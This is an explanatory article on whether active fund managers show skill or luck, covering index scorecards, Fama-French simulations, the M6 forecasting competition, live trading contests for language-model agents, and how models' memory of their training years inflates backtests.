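Counting every fund equally also gives small funds the same weight as large ones. Over the same 20 years, the average domestic fund trailed its index by 2.59% a year, but weighting the funds by their assets reduces the gap to 1.47%. According to LeCompte's *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?*, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue in a 2026 paper that S&P's scorecard understates active funds for this kind of reason, and that investors should look at the share of assets instead of the share of funds. Their objection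 is fair, but a gap of 1.47% a year is still large.

Results over a single year vary widely. Funds Society reports that in a Morningstar study comparing active funds with passive ones, 70% of active emerging-market funds succeeded in the year to June 2026, twice the share of the year before. Only 27% of active US large-cap funds did.

### Luck and skill among managers

About one large-cap fund in ten did beat the index over 15 years. If those managers had skill, they should keep winning.

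S&P also checks whether successful funds keep doing well. Of the large-cap funds in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*. But of those in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice what chance would give. Skill is an unlikely explanation, because 49% of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022 were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with only 6% of those in the earlier top quarter. The most likely reason is that each fund sticks to a style, such as buying fast-growing technology companies, and styles go in and out of favor for years at a time.

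A test of skill therefore has to remove the style first. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, did this for US share funds from 1984 to 2006, in four steps:

1. For each fund, regress the monthly returns on the returns of the whole market, of small companies relative to large ones, and of cheap shares relative to expensive ones. The part that these don't explain is the fund's alpha.
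2. Subtract each fund's alpha from its returns. This creates an artificial history in which no fund has any skill but everything else is as it was.
3. Draw months at random from that history, using the same months for all funds, and estimate every fund's alpha again. Any alpha that appears is luck. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Compare the real funds with the simulated ones. If the best real funds did better than the best simulated ones usually do, some managers have skill.

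The comparison is necessary because luck alone produces impressive records. Among 3,000 funds without skill, about 68 should have a t-statistic above 2.

Cochrane explains the idea in lecture notes with a simpler calculation. If no fund has skill, the spread in funds' average returns over T years should be only σ/√T, where σ is how far a fund typically strays from its benchmark in a year. For example, if σ is 5%, luck gives 16-year averages a spread of 1.25 percentage points. If the actual spread is 1.5 points, the spread in true skill is √(1.5² − 1.25²), or about 0.8 points.

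Fama and French found few funds with enough skill to cover their costs. After they added back the funds' expenses, the very best and very worst funds had more extreme returns than luck alone produced in their simulations, so some managers seem to forecast well and some badly. As a group, active funds held close to the whole market and trailed it by roughly their costs.

The conclusion depends somewhat on how the simulation draws the months. An earlier method by Robert Kosowski and colleagues drew them separately for each fund, ignoring that funds often do well or badly together, and it finds skill more readily. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by the earlier method, and all of them failed by Fama and French's. After fees, the average manager couldn't outperform by either. Campbell Harvey and Yan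 Liu later argued, in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, that the earlier method finds skill where none exists, while Fama and French's can miss real skill because a fund with a short history sometimes ends up with very few months in a simulated run, which makes luck look more powerful than it is.

### Long winning records and their limits

A few investors have records that luck can't plausibly explain. The best-known example among quantitative funds, which trade on statistical models, is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. If its yearly Sharpe ratio was 2, its t-statistic over those 31 years would be about 11, which is too high for even the luckiest of a few thousand funds to reach by chance.

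Medallion is still a poor model for other investors, because it can't grow. Renaissance has kept it at around $10 billion and pays out the profits, mostly to its own staff. If the profits were reinvested at 66% a year, $10 billion would become $1.6 trillion in a decade. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while a much larger Renaissance fund open to outsiders lost about 19%.

A fund's own orders move prices, which limits how much it can earn from a forecast. By a common rule of thumb, the cost per dollar traded rises with the square root of the order's size. If a forecast is worth 0.30% and trading $100 million costs 0.10%, trading $900 million would cost 0.30% and cancel the gain.

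| Size of trade | Cost | Return left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.10% | 0.20% | $200,000 |
| $400 million | 0.20% | 0.10% | $400,000 |
| $900 million | 0.30% | 0 | 0 |

The fund earns the most at $400 million, when its own trading uses up two-thirds of the forecast's value. Adding more money reduces its profit, however good the model is.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) calculate in *The M6 forecasting competition* that Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which picks businesses by judgment, beat the S&P 500 by about 10 percentage points a year from 1965 to 2022. All of that lead came before 2003, and over the next 20 years the two had about the same return. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the lead ended because imitators copied Buffett's methods and the portfolio became very large, though they can't separate these causes from changes in the economy.

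### The M6 competition

Funds rarely publish their forecasts, so we can't tell from their records whether good forecasts lead to good investments. Makridakis and colleagues organized the M6 competition to find out. It covered 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of shares or other assets. The competition ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022, and each team submitted forecasts and a portfolio before each round began. Teams could use any data.

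For each of the 100 assets, a team gave the probability that its return would rank in the lowest fifth, the next fifth, and so on. The score averages the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so small misses are penalized less than large ones, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Giving every fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16. A team with no skill that was always certain an asset would land in the top fifth would average 0.40.

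The investment benchmark was a portfolio split equally among all 100 assets. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (29%) beat the investment benchmark, and 11 (7%) beat both.

If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, the expected number of teams beating both would also be about 11 (163 × 0.233 × 0.288). Among the teams that submitted original forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

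Some of the forecasting skill was probably real. Three teams beat the reference in all twelve months. A team with an even chance each month would do that once in 4,096 attempts, so luck alone should produce almost no such teams among 163. In the investment part, no team beat the reference every month, and one did so in eleven months. Luck alone should produce a record like that about once in every two competitions of this size.

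Because of volatility, a forecast can score well and still be useless for investing. A volatile share is more likely than a broad bond fund to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, and a forecaster who knows this scores better than 0.16 without knowing which shares to buy. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) found this pattern in a follow-up to the competition and called the improvements over the reference largely "non-actionable". The improvements were also small. None of the 11 teams that beat both references improved the forecasting score by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 better forecasters were overconfident, and events they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they expected.

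In the investment part of M6, some teams made about 30% in a year when the reference made 0.5%, and others lost up to 46%. M6 scored teams by dividing their return over the whole competition by the volatility of their daily returns, so the scores must be divided by √240, or about 15.5, to be comparable with yearly Sharpe ratios. The teams' scores had a standard deviation of 9.8, compared with about 15.5 for unskilled teams with unrelated portfolios, so skill isn't needed to explain the spread. Makridakis and colleagues say that one year is too short to separate skill from luck, and they don't claim to have settled whether markets are efficient.

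### Language models with trading accounts

Companies and researchers have since given trading accounts to AI agents built on language models. The US laboratory Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. Each model gets real money and trades without human help, and anyone can look up its gains and losses, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

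In the first season, from mid-October to early November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency futures, which let them take positions several times larger than their accounts.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −31% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −57% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −63% |

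The models lost an average of 28% over the 17 days, while Bitcoin ended close to where it began. Their ranking means very little. If Bitcoin typically moves 2.5% a day, an account holding five times its value in Bitcoin will typically gain or lose about 50% in 17 days, whoever runs it. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days has a standard error of about 4.6, so only a model with a true ratio above 9 would stand out reliably. Heavy average losses are to be expected from frequent, leveraged trading with costs and no useful forecast.

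The second season moved to US shares for about two weeks in late 2025. Each model ran four accounts under different instructions. An experimental version of Grok was the only model with an average gain, about 12%, while the S&P 500 rose about 3%.

Running several accounts for the same model is good practice, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can buy a stock on one run and sell it on the next. Averaging the runs reduces this noise, but not the effect of luck in the period when they all trade. Suppose the luck of a particular fortnight typically shifts a model's result by 10 percentage points, and differences between runs shift it by another 8. One run then has a typical error of √(100 + 64), or 12.8 points, and the average of four has √(100 + 64/4), or 10.8. Adding more runs can't reduce the error below 10.

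Longer tests have had less favourable results than the second season's headline. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days in US shares and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and found that models ranked high on a general chatbot leaderboard didn't necessarily trade well. *StockBench* (2025) simulated four months of trading in 20 large US companies, and most agents struggled to do better than buying and holding the shares. Newer models are much more capable than any of these, but a contest of a few weeks can't show whether they trade better.

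### What a language model remembers

Backtests of such agents cover years instead of weeks and often look excellent, but the language model was trained on text about those years. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators and market data from before the end of their training, though only for some dates. Telling a model to ignore information about later events didn't prevent this. Removing company names from the text didn't reliably help either, because the models could often identify the company from a few details.

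In 2024, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa gave a language model transcripts of company earnings calls from late 2019 and asked it which risks lay ahead. Some of its answers mentioned the coronavirus pandemic, an especially clear sign that the model was using information from after the calls.

Very little memory is needed to make a backtest look good. Suppose a model remembers which way the market moved on 5% of days and guesses on the rest. The average absolute move is 0.8 times the daily volatility, so the strategy earns 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04 volatilities a day, and its yearly Sharpe ratio is

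0.04 × √252 = 0.63

That beats the market's 0.4 without any ability to forecast. If the model remembers 20% of days, the ratio is 2.5.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) compared the returns of several published trading agents before and after the end of their models' training data. The high returns largely disappeared after that point.

Earlier backtests of AI trading agents covered only a few shares over short periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended them to more than 100 shares and two decades, and most of the agents' reported advantage disappeared. The agents were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when they fell. The tests covered years the models had read about, so memory of those years should, if anything, have improved the results.

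Knowledge of a company can also make a model worse at interpreting news about it. When Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin removed company names from headlines in 2023, trading on an OpenAI model's reading of them became more profitable within the training period, especially for large companies. What the model had learned about well-known companies had apparently biased its reading of the news. Memory can therefore raise or lower results, as it did for time-series models trained on future returns, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for the bias.

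An AI model can be tested cleanly only on data from after its training ended, and there is never much of it. A model that finished training a year ago has one clean year, over which a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1. By then its developer has usually replaced it, and the new model's clean record begins only when its own training ends.
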